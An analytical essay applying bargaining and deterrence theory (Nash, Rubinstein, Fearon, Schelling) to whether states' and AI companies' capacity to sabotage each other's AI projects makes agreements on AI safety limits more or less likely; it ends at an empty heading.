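# Whether Mutual Capacity to Retaliate Weakens Incentives to Agree on AI Safety Terms

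## What mutual retaliation and safety terms mean

Two parties have a mutual capacity to retaliate when each can hurt the other in response to the other's actions. The United States and the Soviet Union had it with nuclear weapons. The leading states in artificial intelligence may already be able to retaliate against one another's data centers, and AI companies can retaliate more mildly through the market and the courts. The same parties may also want to agree on safety terms, which are limits or duties meant to reduce the danger of AI, such as a cap on training, inspections, incident reports, or a pause. People disagree about whether the capacity to retaliate makes such agreements more or less attractive, partly because they have different kinds of retaliation and incentive in mind.

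### A limit on automated research

Suppose two states, A and B, each run large AI projects and can damage each other's by corrupting a training run through a cyberattack, cutting the power to a data center or, as a last resort, firing missiles. They are negotiating a limit on fully automated AI research. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call such research an "intelligence recursion" and distinguish it from research in which AI systems only assist people. In their example, an AI system does world-class research at about 100 times the human pace, and its owner makes 10,000 copies, which design the next generation. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

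A limit would protect State A whether B's automated research succeeded or failed. If B succeeded first, it might gain what Hendrycks and colleagues call a strategic monopoly, a dominance so complete that rivals depend on its will. If B lost control of the research, the resulting systems would endanger A as well. B would also have less reason to sabotage A's project if that project stayed within the limit. B would gain the same benefits from a limit on A.

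By agreeing to limit AI development, each state would give up the chance to reach advanced AI first, with a lead that might last for years, and any economic and scientific benefits of faster research. Each would also risk keeping to the limit while the other broke it in secret, and each would have to let the other check its compliance. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that the civilian and military uses of AI overlap so closely that monitors would need access to a state's military and economic secrets.

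How a government weighs all this depends heavily on how likely it thinks a loss of control is and how much of that risk it will bear. Hendrycks and colleagues consider loss of control "highly likely and the default" once anyone starts a full-speed recursion. A government that doubts this forecast will concede less to get a limit. Hendrycks and colleagues also fear that officials in a race would accept a double-digit percentage risk rather than fall behind a rival. For comparison, they note that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere.

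No such negotiation is known to be under way, but the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that the two countries had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. An alert channel is a light safety term, and nothing on Bessent's list would restrict what either country may build.

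### Threats, red lines and standoffs

What A will accept in the talks depends on what it expects if they fail. Bargaining theory calls this no-agreement outcome the disagreement point or threat point. It might be an open race, a war, or a standoff in which threats alone hold both sides back. In a standoff, each state avoids automated research because it expects the other to wreck the project. From the outside, this looks the same as compliance with a limit, but neither state has promised anything, no inspectors visit, and either state may start the research once it thinks it can escape retaliation.

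A standoff rests on deterrence, the practice of discouraging someone from an unwanted act. Mazarr's *Understanding Deterrence* (2021) distinguishes deterrence by denial, which makes the act unlikely to succeed, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens to harm the aggressor even if the act succeeds. A state protecting its data centers from sabotage practices denial when it hides them, hardens them or builds sp   ares, and punishment when it threatens to retaliate. The distinction also applies to the saboteur's threats. If B warns that it will disable any data center that A uses for automated research, that is mostly denial, because the research would fail. If B warns that it will black out A's cities, that is punishment, because A might still finish the research. Mazarr reports that most classic studies rate denial as more reliable, since an aggressor may doubt that the defender would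 carry out a threat to punish.

That doubt is about credibility. A threat is credible if the other side believes the threatener has both the means and the will to carry it out. A state with excellent cyberweapons does not deter a rival that thinks they do not work. Karl Mueller, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, discusses a further difficulty with attacks on AI projects, which is that an attacker who expects to stay hidden has little reason to fear punishment. If A cannot tell who corrupted its training run, or whether anyone did, it has nobody to retaliate against. Mueller adds that attacks subtle enough to hide may also do less damage.

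A deterring party also has to state its red line, the act that it says will trigger its response. Freedman (2021), in *The Evolution of Deterrence Strategy and Research*, writes that deterrence works best when red lines are unambiguous, have stood for a long time, touch vital interests and are backed by known capabilities. A red line against automated research would start out with few of these advantages. An army crossing a border is easy to recognize, but the point at which AI systems stop assisting researchers and start replacing them is not. Mueller notes that precision also has a drawback, because an opponent who knows exactly where the line is can go right up to it.

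The simplest response to threaten is retaliation in kind, or answering an act with the same sort of act. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, gives the example of two states that leave each other's spy satellites alone because each would shoot down the other's in return. Mueller doubts that this kind of threat would protect AI projects. If A is ahead, B could sabotage A's best project knowing that A would then wreck B's weaker one. Both would lose a project, but B would have closed the gap. Mueller compares this to a chess player giving up a rook for a queen. To deter B, A would have to threaten something worse than an equal exchange, which B may find harder to believe.

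Two parties are mutually vulnerable when each can do the other grave harm and neither can prevent it. This is a stronger condition than a mutual capacity to retaliate. Two states that could only delay each other's AI projects by a few weeks could retaliate, but they would not be mutually vulnerable in this sense.

Nuclear mutual assured destruction (MAD) is the standard case of mutual vulnerability. In his speech *Mutual Deterrence*, U.S. Secretary of Defense McNamara (1967) said the United States had to be able to absorb a surprise nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker as a functioning society, and the attacker had to believe that the United States could and would do so. He estimated that 400 of the weapons on alert, averaging more than a megaton each, could destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. The alert forces carried more than 2,200. MAD exists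 when both sides have this ability. Neither can then gain by striking first, because the victim's surviving weapons, many of them on submarines, would destroy the attacker in return. Missile defenses can be destabilizing, as McNamara explained to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in June 1967 (National Security Archive, 2021). He expected a heavy American system to push the Soviets into building enough offensive weapons to cancel its advantage (U.S. Department of Defense, *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*, 1967). In 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited such defenses and so kept each country vulnerable to the other.

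Fearon argues in his chapter of the 2025 collection that even very advanced AI would leave this nuclear condition in place and at most add new means of harm. Hendrycks and colleagues see a similar vulnerability in AI projects themselves. Under their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a name modeled on mutual assured destruction, rivals sabotage a state's bid for AI dominance.

### What retaliation can answer

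A party can retaliate against an attack, a rival's race for dominance, a breach of an agreement, or an attempt to enforce one. Each kind of retaliation may affect willingness to agree differently. The company examples below are hypothetical, though Mueller mentions that AI companies might attack their commercial rivals.

States and companies can retaliate against attacks. If state A's hackers corrupt one of state B's training runs, B can corrupt one of A's. If a rival steals a company's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system), the company can cut the rival off from its services. The threat of retaliation makes it safer to go without an agreement, so there is less reason to negotiate a ban on sabotage. It has little effect on the incentive to agree on a limit to automated research, because a state can do that research at home without attacking anyone.

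A state may also respond to a rival's bid for dominance, even if the rival has neither attacked it nor broken a promise. If state B learns that state A has begun to automate its AI research in such a bid, B might disable A's data center. B might instead start its own program, much as a company might cut short its safety tests because a competitor has announced an early release. Reliable sabotage would make an agreed limit on such research less useful, since it would already stop what the limit forbids. If B races instead, having no agreement becomes more dangerous for both sides, so a limit is worth more.

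After A and B sign, inspectors may find that A is running more automated research than the limit allows. B can then suspend its own compliance until A returns to the terms. Similarly, if two companies promise to pause at the same level of capability and one never stops training, the other can resume. In these cases, the capacity to retaliate strengthens the incentive to agree, because A's promise is worth more to B if B can punish A for breaking it. This depends on verification, the means by which each party checks that the other is keeping to the terms, because B cannot punish a breach it does not detect.

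When one party to an agreement punishes another for a breach, the punished party can retaliate, which is called counter-punishment. For example, if B disables a data center where A broke an agreed limit, A might take down part of B's power grid. Among companies, a group of developers might expel a member for violating a joint testing standard, and the expelled company might respond with an antitrust suit. If B expects counter-punishment, it may leave breaches unpunished. A can work that out in advance, so the agreement is worth less to B even before anyone signs it.

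The same tools serve all four purposes, which makes a general answer difficult. Software that can break into A's data centers lets B avenge an attack, halt a bid for dominance, punish a breach, or resist punishment for a breach of its own. More of it may therefore raise the value of an agreement in one way while lowering it in another. Companies are in a somewhat different position because, unlike states, they are subject to courts and regulators that can enforce a contract.

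### Three questions about incentives

The phrase "weakens incentives" is as loose as "retaliation". It could mean that a party no longer wants any agreement, holds out for better terms, or would sign an agreement and then break it.

A party wants an agreement only if it prefers some deal on offer to the outcome without one. The deals that both parties prefer to that outcome make up the bargaining range. If one party expects to do better without a deal than under any terms the other could accept, the range is empty. Threats matter because they change what each side expects if it walks away.

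Suppose instead that the range holds several deals. A, which owns more AI chips, wants to limit the number of AI systems that may do research unsupervised. B wants a cap on total computing power, which would burden A more. Both prefer either limit to no deal. Fearon calls this a bargaining problem, in which several workable agreements would leave everyone better off but the parties rank them differently. Each side makes offers or waits, and has reason to hide the least it would accept. A party with a strong threat may hold out longer while wanting a deal just as much, so a stalled negotiation is weak evidence that the parties have lost interest.

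A separate difficulty is the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one party would later gain by breaking it and cannot bind itself not to. Under the limit, A and B might each do best by cheating while the other complied, although both would be worse off if both cheated. A state may badly want a limit and ask for little, yet still be unable to convince its rival that it would honor the terms once a breakthrough was within reach.

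One change can affect the three answers differently. In Fearon's model, states first bargain over a deal and then live under it. The more they value future dealings, the easier the deal is to enforce, because a cheater has more cooperation to lose. But valuing the future more can also make them bargain harder and delay agreement, because better terms would benefit them for longer. Fearon derived this result for patience and the expectation of future dealings, not for AI or growing powers of retaliation.

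### The two opposing arguments

One side holds that the capacity to retaliate weakens the incentive to agree because it already provides the protection an agreement would bring. If each state expects its rivals to sabotage any bid for dominance, no state makes one, and all of them avoid the dangers of runaway research without opening their laboratories to inspectors or relying on a rival's promise. Hendrycks and colleagues write that this dynamic stabilizes the situation "without lengthy treaty negotiations". A state that is already safe has little reason to make concessions for the same protection, and if its rival still wants a treaty, it can hold out for terms that suit it.

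The other side holds that the capacity to retaliate strengthens the incentive to agree, because it makes failure to agree more dangerous and promises enforceable. States that can wreck each other's projects cannot count on winning a race, so they give up little by accepting a limit. Until they settle what is allowed and how to check it, each risks having a rival mistake an ordinary data center for a bid for dominance and attack it. Once they have signed, the same weapons give each state a reason to comply. This argument also appears in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which warns that "without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged" and adds that the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand inspections from their rivals.

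## How threats change what each side gains from agreeing

Both arguments depend on what each side would get if the talks failed. In 1950, the mathematician John Nash worked out how that outcome should shape a deal between two rational parties, and in 1953 he extended his model to let them choose their threats. His models explain how threats change the terms of a deal, but not why two parties with something to gain would fail to reach one.

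### Nash's bargaining solution

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked how much two people should each expect to gain from the chance to bargain. He assumed that both are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences. He measured their satisfaction in utility, a number that is higher for outcomes a person likes more. An even chance of two outcomes has a utility equal to the average of theirs. He set the utility of not cooperating at zero, so the utility of a deal measures how much a person gains compared with having no deal.

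Nash then listed conditions that a reasonable solution should meet. The two should never settle on a deal if another would leave both better off. If their positions are symmetrical, they should gain equally. Removing deals they would not have chosen should not change their choice. The choice should not depend on the units used to measure utility. Nash proved that the only solution that meets all these conditions is to pick the deal that maximizes the product of their gains.

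In Nash's example, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gives up things worth 8 to him for things worth 20, so he gains 12. Jack gives up things worth 4 to him for things worth 9, so he gains 5. The product of their gains is 60, and no other swap gives a higher product. The two gains are measured on separate scales, so Bill's larger number does not mean that he got the better deal.

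The solution is simpler if the parties can pay each other in something that both value equally, such as money. Then they have a fixed total to divide, and each gets the same profit. Suppose a deal is worth a total of T, and A and B would get dA and dB without it. The surplus is T − dA − dB, and each side receives its no-agreement payoff plus half of that surplus. For A this comes to

dA + (T − dA − dB)/2 = (T + dA − dB)/2.

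States rarely pay each other cash for arms limits, but they can trade concessions on chips, tariffs or the terms themselves, so the formula is a fair first approximation.

The last part of the formula shows that A's share depends on the difference between the two no-agreement payoffs, not on their level. A threat that would hurt both sides equally therefore does not change the shares.

The model also assumes that the parties will agree. Nash considered only cases in which both people could gain, and he reasoned that two rational people "would simply agree" to the solution. In the model, threats can therefore change how the gains are divided, but they never prevent a deal that would benefit both sides. An argument that retaliation prevents agreement needs a further assumption. One possibility is that the capacity to retaliate makes the no-agreement outcome so good for the parties that no deal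 can improve on it. Another is that the parties lack the full information Nash assumed they had.

### An example with three no-agreement outcomes

Suppose A and B are negotiating the limit on automated AI research, and the limit is worth 10 to each. Inspections reduce that value by 3, because inspectors interrupt the work and may learn military or commercial secrets, so an agreement is worth 7 to each side. The numbers here and below are invented, but we can use them to compare an open race, a race in which each side also sabotages the other, and a standoff.

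| If the talks fail | Payoff to each without a deal | Payoff to each with a deal | Gain from agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Both race and sabotage each other | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| Standoff | 8 | 7 | −1 |

A and B sign if they would otherwise race, and they have twice as much reason to sign if they would also sabotage each other. They refuse if the alternative is a standoff. Those who think retaliation strengthens the incentive to agree and those who think it weakens it could both accept this table. They disagree about whether states with powerful means of sabotage would use them or deter each other.

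A and B each have good reason to refuse the agreement, since it would give them 7 and the standoff gives them 8. Other countries might still be worse off without the agreement, because they would bear some of the danger if the standoff collapsed and have no say in whether it continues.

Whether states agree depends as much on the burden of inspections as on the threats. If inspections imposed no burden, the agreement would be worth 10, more than even the standoff. Two states in a standoff would accept inspections that reduced each side's payoff by up to 2. That limit rises to 6 for states that would otherwise race, and to 9 for those facing both racing and sabotage. So a capacity to retaliate makes intrusive inspections easier to accept if it leads to open conflict, and harder to accept if it keeps the peace.

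### Unequal threats

Now suppose that A would get 0 without a deal and B would get 3. The deal is worth 20 in total, and inspections cost nothing. The surplus is 20 − 0 − 3 = 17, and each side gets half of it, 8.5, on top of its no-deal payoff. A gets 8.5, and B gets 3 + 8.5 = 11.5. If both had expected 0 without a deal, each would have received 10, so B's better no-deal payoff moves 1.5 from A to B.

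A could win back the 1.5 by raising its own no-agreement payoff by 3 or lowering B's by 3. It could even gain from a threat that would hurt A itself if carried out, as long as it would hurt B more. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) extended his theory to cover such threats. Each party first chooses a threat that it must carry out if there is no deal, and the two then bargain with those threats in place.

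In the race from the table, each side gets 4 if the talks fail and there is no sabotage. Suppose an act of sabotage lowers the victim's payoff by 2 and the saboteur's by 1, perhaps because it uses up a secret way into the rival's computers. If only A threatens sabotage, the no-agreement payoffs become 3 for A and 2 for B. With 20 to divide, A now gets 10.5 and B gets 9.5. B can restore the even split by threatening sabotage too, which lowers both no-agreement payoffs to 1. Each side does better by making the threat whether or not the other makes it, so both do, and they share the 20 exactly as they would have without any threats. But if the talks then fail for some other reason, each side gets 1 instead of 4.

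Some proposals for dealing with China rely on such a threat. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal to slow AI development if it would be stuck permanently in second place. He wants the United States to be ready to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. In Nash's terms, the threat would make China worse off without a deal and so make more deals acceptable to it. But China might have threats of its own, and equally damaging ones would cancel any effect the American threat had on the terms.

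The weak point of the 1953 model is the rule that each side must carry out its threat. Once the talks fail, A gains nothing by taking a loss of 1 to inflict a loss of 2 on B, so B may not believe that A would do it. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, strengthen the case for Nash's solution by studying parties that deal with each other indefinitely and can sign contracts. They find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem there than in Nash's setting, where the parties meet once.

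### Threats that nobody would carry out

Nash described what a deal should look like but did not model the offers that lead to it. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein modeled those offers. A proposes a division, and B either accepts it or waits until the next round and makes its own proposal. They take turns until someone accepts. Each values a payoff in the next round at only a fraction δ of the same payoff now, so delay makes any given deal worth less to both.

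If the proposer keeps a share x, the other side gets 1 − x. The other side will accept if this is at least as good as waiting to become the proposer and keeping x a round later, which is worth δx. The proposer offers just enough, so 1 − x = δx, and x = 1/(1 + δ). With δ at 0.9, the proposer gets about 53 percent and the other side 47 percent. As δ approaches 1, the split approaches 50–50. The two sides reach a deal on the first offer.

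Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, connected this process to Nash's solution. They compared bargainers who settle because they are impatient with those who settle because the talks might break down. When the pressure to settle is very slight, both versions lead to Nash's division, but only if the modeler uses the proper no-agreement payoffs. These are the payoffs each side receives during the talks if the bargainers are impatient, or would receive after a breakdown if the talks might break down.

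What a party could get by walking out, which economists call an outside option, is different from both of these. Suppose again that A and B have 20 to divide. Each gets nothing while they talk, and B can leave at any time and collect 3. They still split the 20 evenly. B expects about 10 if it stays, so it would not leave for 3, and A has no reason to offer more to keep it there. Putting the 3 into Nash's formula as B's no-agreement payoff would wrongly give B 11.5. If B could collect 12 by leaving, A would have to take the threat seriously and would offer 12, keeping 8.

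In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested this in the laboratory. They report that the prediction did well against economists' usual method of treating the outside option as the no-agreement payoff.

If the same logic holds for AI, a threat to disable a rival's data centers after failed talks will win no concessions when both sides know that the side making the threat would rather keep talking. Harm inflicted during the talks can still affect bargaining, because it changes how much each side loses by delaying. A state whose laboratories keep training new models while its diplomats meet may lose little by waiting for better terms. Regular sabotage would give it more reason to hurry.

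### Commitment and chance

The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), explained how a party might profit from a threat it would prefer not to carry out, by giving up its freedom to back down. Schelling imagined a buyer who wants to pay no more than $16,000 for a house worth $20,000 to him. The buyer makes a binding bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him. If the seller knows about the bet, he can take the $16,000 or lose the sale.

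A government could try something similar by promising its public that it will disable any foreign project that crosses a red line, so that backing down would be humiliating. But commitments are risky for both sides. If the seller had already made his own bet that he would never accept less than $18,000, there would be no sale, even though both would have gained from any price between what the house is worth to him and $20,000.

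Schelling also described threats that leave something to chance. A government that would never deliberately start a nuclear war can still take steps that make an accidental one more likely. He compared the brink of war to a curved slope on which a person might slip, rather than a cliff edge from which a person chooses whether to jump. An opponent who doubts that anyone would jump may still worry about slipping. This fits the result on breakdowns above. B's threat to walk out for 3 had no effect because B would never do it. If the talks might collapse without either side choosing to end them, the payoffs of 0 and 3 matter, and the division moves back toward 8.5 and 11.5.

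*Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020) models two bargainers who each choose how tough to be, where being tougher always raises the risk of a breakdown. In this model, two similar bargainers split the total equally, and one who is more averse to risk settles for less. A government that fears an AI disaster more than its rival does could likewise settle for less.

The risk of collapse also lowers the value of a standoff. In the example, A and B preferred a standoff worth 8 to an agreement worth 7, but the standoff is worth 8 only if it lasts. Suppose it has a probability q of collapsing into racing and sabotage, which is worth 1. Its expected value is then 8(1 − q) + q, or 8 − 7q. If q is above one in seven, both sides would prefer the agreement and its inspections.

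### Which payoffs fit an AI race

Writers on the AI race mostly model it as one of two games, the prisoner's dilemma or the trust dilemma. In both, two states each decide whether to race or hold back, and both prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race. In a trust dilemma, each state prefers to hold back if it expects its rival to do the same, and races only if it expects the rival to race.

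RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* uses the prisoner's dilemma, the more pessimistic game. Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), prefer the trust dilemma, which they call the stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. For the United States and China, they write, the stag includes preventing mistakes, such as a spiral of escalation that starts when one side overestimates the threat from the other.

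Which game fits a conflict can depend on which decision is being modeled. A forum post called *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* uses nuclear weapons as an example. Building them lowers a state's payoff by 1, but a state that gets them first can take 2 from its rival. If only one state builds, it gains 1 and its rival loses 2. If both build, each loses 1. Each state does better by building whatever its rival does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Using the weapons is a different game, because both states would be destroyed. Two AI powers might likewise feel compelled to build the means of sabotage but still have good reason not to use them.

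Katzke and Futerman (2024) make the most detailed case for the trust dilemma in *The Manhattan Trap*. They respond to people who want the United States to race for artificial superintelligence, an AI system that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. Those people assume that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care above all about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and try to show that racing would then be extremely dangerous.

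One danger is war. A system with a decisive military advantage would have to overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent, so China or Russia would have reason to attack an American project before it was finished. They might judge a limited attack with cyberweapons or conventional missiles less risky than permanent insecurity. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might avoid such an attack. Its rivals might not realize what superintelligence could do, but then they would not be racing, and the United States would not need to race either. The United States might keep the project secret, but the energy use, construction and supply chains would probably reveal it. Or its rivals might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody would have time for safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise warns that an AI race would make a crisis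 over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

The other dangers are loss of control and the concentration of power. A decisive advantage requires very rapid progress, because rivals could match slower progress or intervene to stop it. Rapid progress would leave researchers little time to learn how to control each new system. Even if they succeeded, whoever commanded the system would have as great an advantage over fellow citizens as over foreign armies. Katzke and Futerman think this might end American democracy.

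Katzke and Futerman illustrate the resulting game with numbers. Mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, and a mutual race is worth 1 to each. If only one state races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Suppose a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability p. Holding back is then worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better if p is above 1/9, or about 11 percent. They therefore believe that verification could support an agreement even if it were far from perfect. They also doubt that a treaty would need strong enforcement, since fear of the war that a race might cause could be enough.

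Craig Martin and Michael Kelly (2026) argue in the Just Security article *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. In their second article for the site, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), they argue that AI development and deployment can be limited in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also argue, in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

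Restraint is rational for a state that trusts the other to hold back only if racing alone is worth less to it than mutual restraint. It is not enough for mutual restraint to be better for each state than a mutual race, because that is also true in a prisoner's dilemma, where both states race anyway.

### How much depends on the payoff from racing alone

Katzke and Futerman assign racing alone a payoff of 2, far below the 10 for mutual restraint. If racing alone were worth 9 and the other payoffs stayed the same, a state would hold back only if it thought its rival was more likely than not to do so. At 12, a state would race even if it were sure its rival would hold back, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. People who expect to control superintelligence and do not expect rivals to attack will assign racing alone a high payoff. President Trump has repeatedly said that the nation that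 leads in AI "wins", according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026), which suggests a payoff higher than 2.

Another example in *The Manhattan Trap* is much less favorable to restraint. The United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 90 percent chance of controlling it. It also thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will go ahead if the United States holds back, and it considers that outcome as bad as losing control. A government that cares about its survival therefore goes ahead, because doing so carries a 10 percent risk of disaster instead of 20 percent. Katzke and Futerman use the example to show that a state may rationally gamble with human survival when it sees a more likely threat to itself.

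In this example, the United States would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent sure that China would too, which is far higher than 11 percent. Katzke and Futerman could fairly answer that the example leaves out war and the threat to democracy. If those raised the risk of going ahead to 50 percent, the United States would need to be only 50 percent sure that China would hold back. The risk would have to be 89 percent for 11 percent confidence to be enough. Their argument for restraint may be sound, but the claim that weak verification would be enough depends on the risk of racing being very high.

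The capacity to retaliate can make a state more pessimistic about racing alone. Suppose racing alone is worth 12 if it succeeds, but only 1 if a rival sabotages it. If sabotage works with probability s, racing alone is worth 12 − 11s on average. This is less than 10, the value of both sides holding back, once s exceeds 2/11, or about 18 percent. Even fairly unreliable sabotage could therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, in which an agreement with inspections can give each side the confidence to hold back. But the ability to sabotage a lone racer also protects a state that holds back on its own. If that protection is strong enough, each state will hold back whatever it expects the other to do, resulting in a standoff without an agreement.

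The size of one side's lead also affects what each gains from agreeing. An article in Lawfare argues that the closer a contest for powerful military technology is, the more sense a truce makes for both sides. Cooperation could help both get transformative AI at about the same time and so preserve the balance of power. A state with a long lead has more to give up by agreeing. Katzke and Futerman argue that it also has more to fear, because a rival with no hope of winning has the strongest reason to attack.

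The two states may also have different payoffs. Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, writes that Chinese companies and officials think runaway self-improvement is still a long way off, partly because China has less computing power. He asks why they would agree to slow down when they see no crisis coming and are trying to catch up. If China has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma and would rather race alone than join in mutual restraint, it will race whatever the United States does. The United States can work this out and will race too, even if it has the payoffs of a trust dilemma and would have kept to a limit that China also kept.

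Chan does see limited signs that Beijing is taking large-scale dangers more seriously, especially in cybersecurity. The two governments might therefore both gain from agreeing to terms on cyberattacks before they would both gain from agreeing to a general slowdown.

Companies may also have different payoffs from states. A column in the Brazilian magazine Exame, *Ninguém freia sozinho* (2026) ("No one brakes alone"), describes AI developers as being in a prisoner's dilemma. A company that slows down alone loses customers, talent and capital, perhaps for good, so each speeds up however much its executives worry about the risks. The column also points out that the harm from a badly designed model falls on third parties. This weakens the comparison with Katzke and Futerman's states, which hold back because they expect to be among the victims. A global catastrophe would hurt the company too, but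 it can avoid much of the harm from smaller accidents unless courts or regulators make it pay.

Even if both states have the payoffs of a trust dilemma, each still needs evidence about the other. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, writes that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, told Fox News that China had "already rejected" a slowdown and that nobody could verify its compliance, the Associated Press reported. Sacks was arguing against a slowdown, so he is not a neutral source on what China would accept. The understandings the two governments reached that September do not settle whether either side can be confident in the other's restraint, because they include no means of verification or enforcement, as War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence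 Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out.

Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about verification, but only for a narrow treaty. They agree that limits on AI in general would probably fail, because military and civilian uses are so hard to tell apart. But they think a superintelligence project would need enormous data centers that satellites could see. States could also keep these data centers separate from the computers that run their military AI, so that inspectors would learn fewer secrets. They acknowledge that verification would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less computing power. A limit on automated research might be harder to check from the start, since AI systems could do the research in the same data centers that serve ordinary customers. Inspectors would then have to look inside, which two states in a standoff might well refuse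 to allow.

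## Why two sides may fail to agree although both would gain

In Nash's models, two parties always reach a deal if one would benefit both. But states sometimes fight wars that leave both sides worse off than a settlement would have. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why rational governments would fight such wars. His answers, and later work that builds on them, explain when a capacity to retaliate helps two sides settle and when it makes settling harder.

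### What fighting would cost

Suppose A and B dispute something worth 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and fighting causes A to lose cA and B to lose cB, whoever wins. Fighting is worth p − cA to A, so A will accept any share larger than that. It is worth 1 − p − cB to B, so B will accept any division that leaves A with less than p + cB. Both sides therefore prefer any split that gives A between p − cA and p + cB to fighting. The width of this bargaining range is cA + cB.

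If A has a 60 percent chance of winning and each side's cost is 0.1, both prefer any deal that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 to conflict. If the threat of retaliation raises each side's cost to 0.3, the range widens to between 0.3 and 0.9.

A wider range does not always make a new agreement more likely, because both sides may prefer the existing arrangement to conflict. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) adds the existing division to the model. Suppose A now holds 0.4. When the harm from conflict is 0.1, A could expect 0.5 from fighting, so it demands more, and B does better to concede 0.1 than to fight. When the harm is 0.3, A could expect only 0.3 from fighting, so it accepts its 0.4 and B has no need to offer more. The same could happen with AI. If A could stop B's automated research only by starting a conflict that would hurt A more than the research does, A will tolerate the research,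 and B can refuse to limit it.

### Hidden strength and bluffing

The analysis so far covers only cases where both sides know each other's strength. Fearon's explanation of why bargaining fails begins with private information. Governments know things about their own capabilities and resolve that their rivals do not, and they have a motive to bluff.

Suppose B thinks A's chance of winning is either 0.4 or 0.8, with equal probability, and each side's cost of war is 0.1. A weak A would accept 0.3, and a strong A would insist on 0.7. If B offers 0.7, it avoids war for certain and keeps 0.3. If it offers 0.3, a weak A accepts and B keeps 0.7, but a strong A fights and B expects only 0.1. The low offer gives B 0.4 on average, which is more than 0.3, so B makes it and accepts a 50% chance of war. A strong A cannot prevent this by announcing its strength, because a weak A would announce the same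 thing to get 0.7.

The threat of retaliation can remove B's incentive to gamble on a low offer. If conflict costs each side 0.3, a strong A will accept as little as 0.5 and a weak A as little as 0.1. The safe offer now leaves B with 0.5, while the low offer still gives B only 0.4 on average, so B makes the safe offer and there is no war.

That works only if both sides know how much the retaliation would hurt. Suppose both know at first that A's chance of winning a war is 0.6 and that each side's cost would be 0.1. B offers 0.5, and A accepts. Then B acquires cyberweapons that would raise A's cost to 0.5 if they got through A's defenses. Only A knows whether they would, and B thinks the two outcomes are equally likely. If B cuts its offer to 0.1, A will accept only if its defenses are weak. B keeps 0.9 if A accepts and can expect 0.3 from the war if A refuses, an average of 0.6. That is more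 than the 0.5 B had before, so B makes the lower offer, which creates a 50% risk of war where there was none. Cyberweapons are especially prone to this problem because B can hardly prove that they work without showing A what to repair.

Erik Gartzke argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's conditions for war, including private information, are necessary but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

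### Prizes that cannot be split

Fearon also considered stakes that the parties cannot divide. He accepted that such a stake could in principle leave no deal that both sides prefer to war, but doubted that this happens often, since governments can usually link one issue to another or compensate the loser. Superintelligence might be an exception, because if the first state to build it gained lasting dominance over all others, two states could not divide that dominance between them.

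Powell argues that two sides can still find a deal they both prefer to war when the stake is indivisible. If A has a 60 percent chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of the prize's value, the war is worth 0.48 of the prize to A and 0.32 to B. A lottery with the same odds is worth 0.6 and 0.4, because it destroys nothing. But the loser of the lottery could reject the result and fight anyway. Powell compares this to a contract dispute, in which both parties gain from cheap arbitration only if the ruling binds the loser. He therefore treats indivisibility as a commitment problem. This suggests that two states could both prefer some arrangement for superintelligence, such as joint control or a ban, to a conflict, and still reject it because neither trusts the other to keep to it.

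### When power is about to shift

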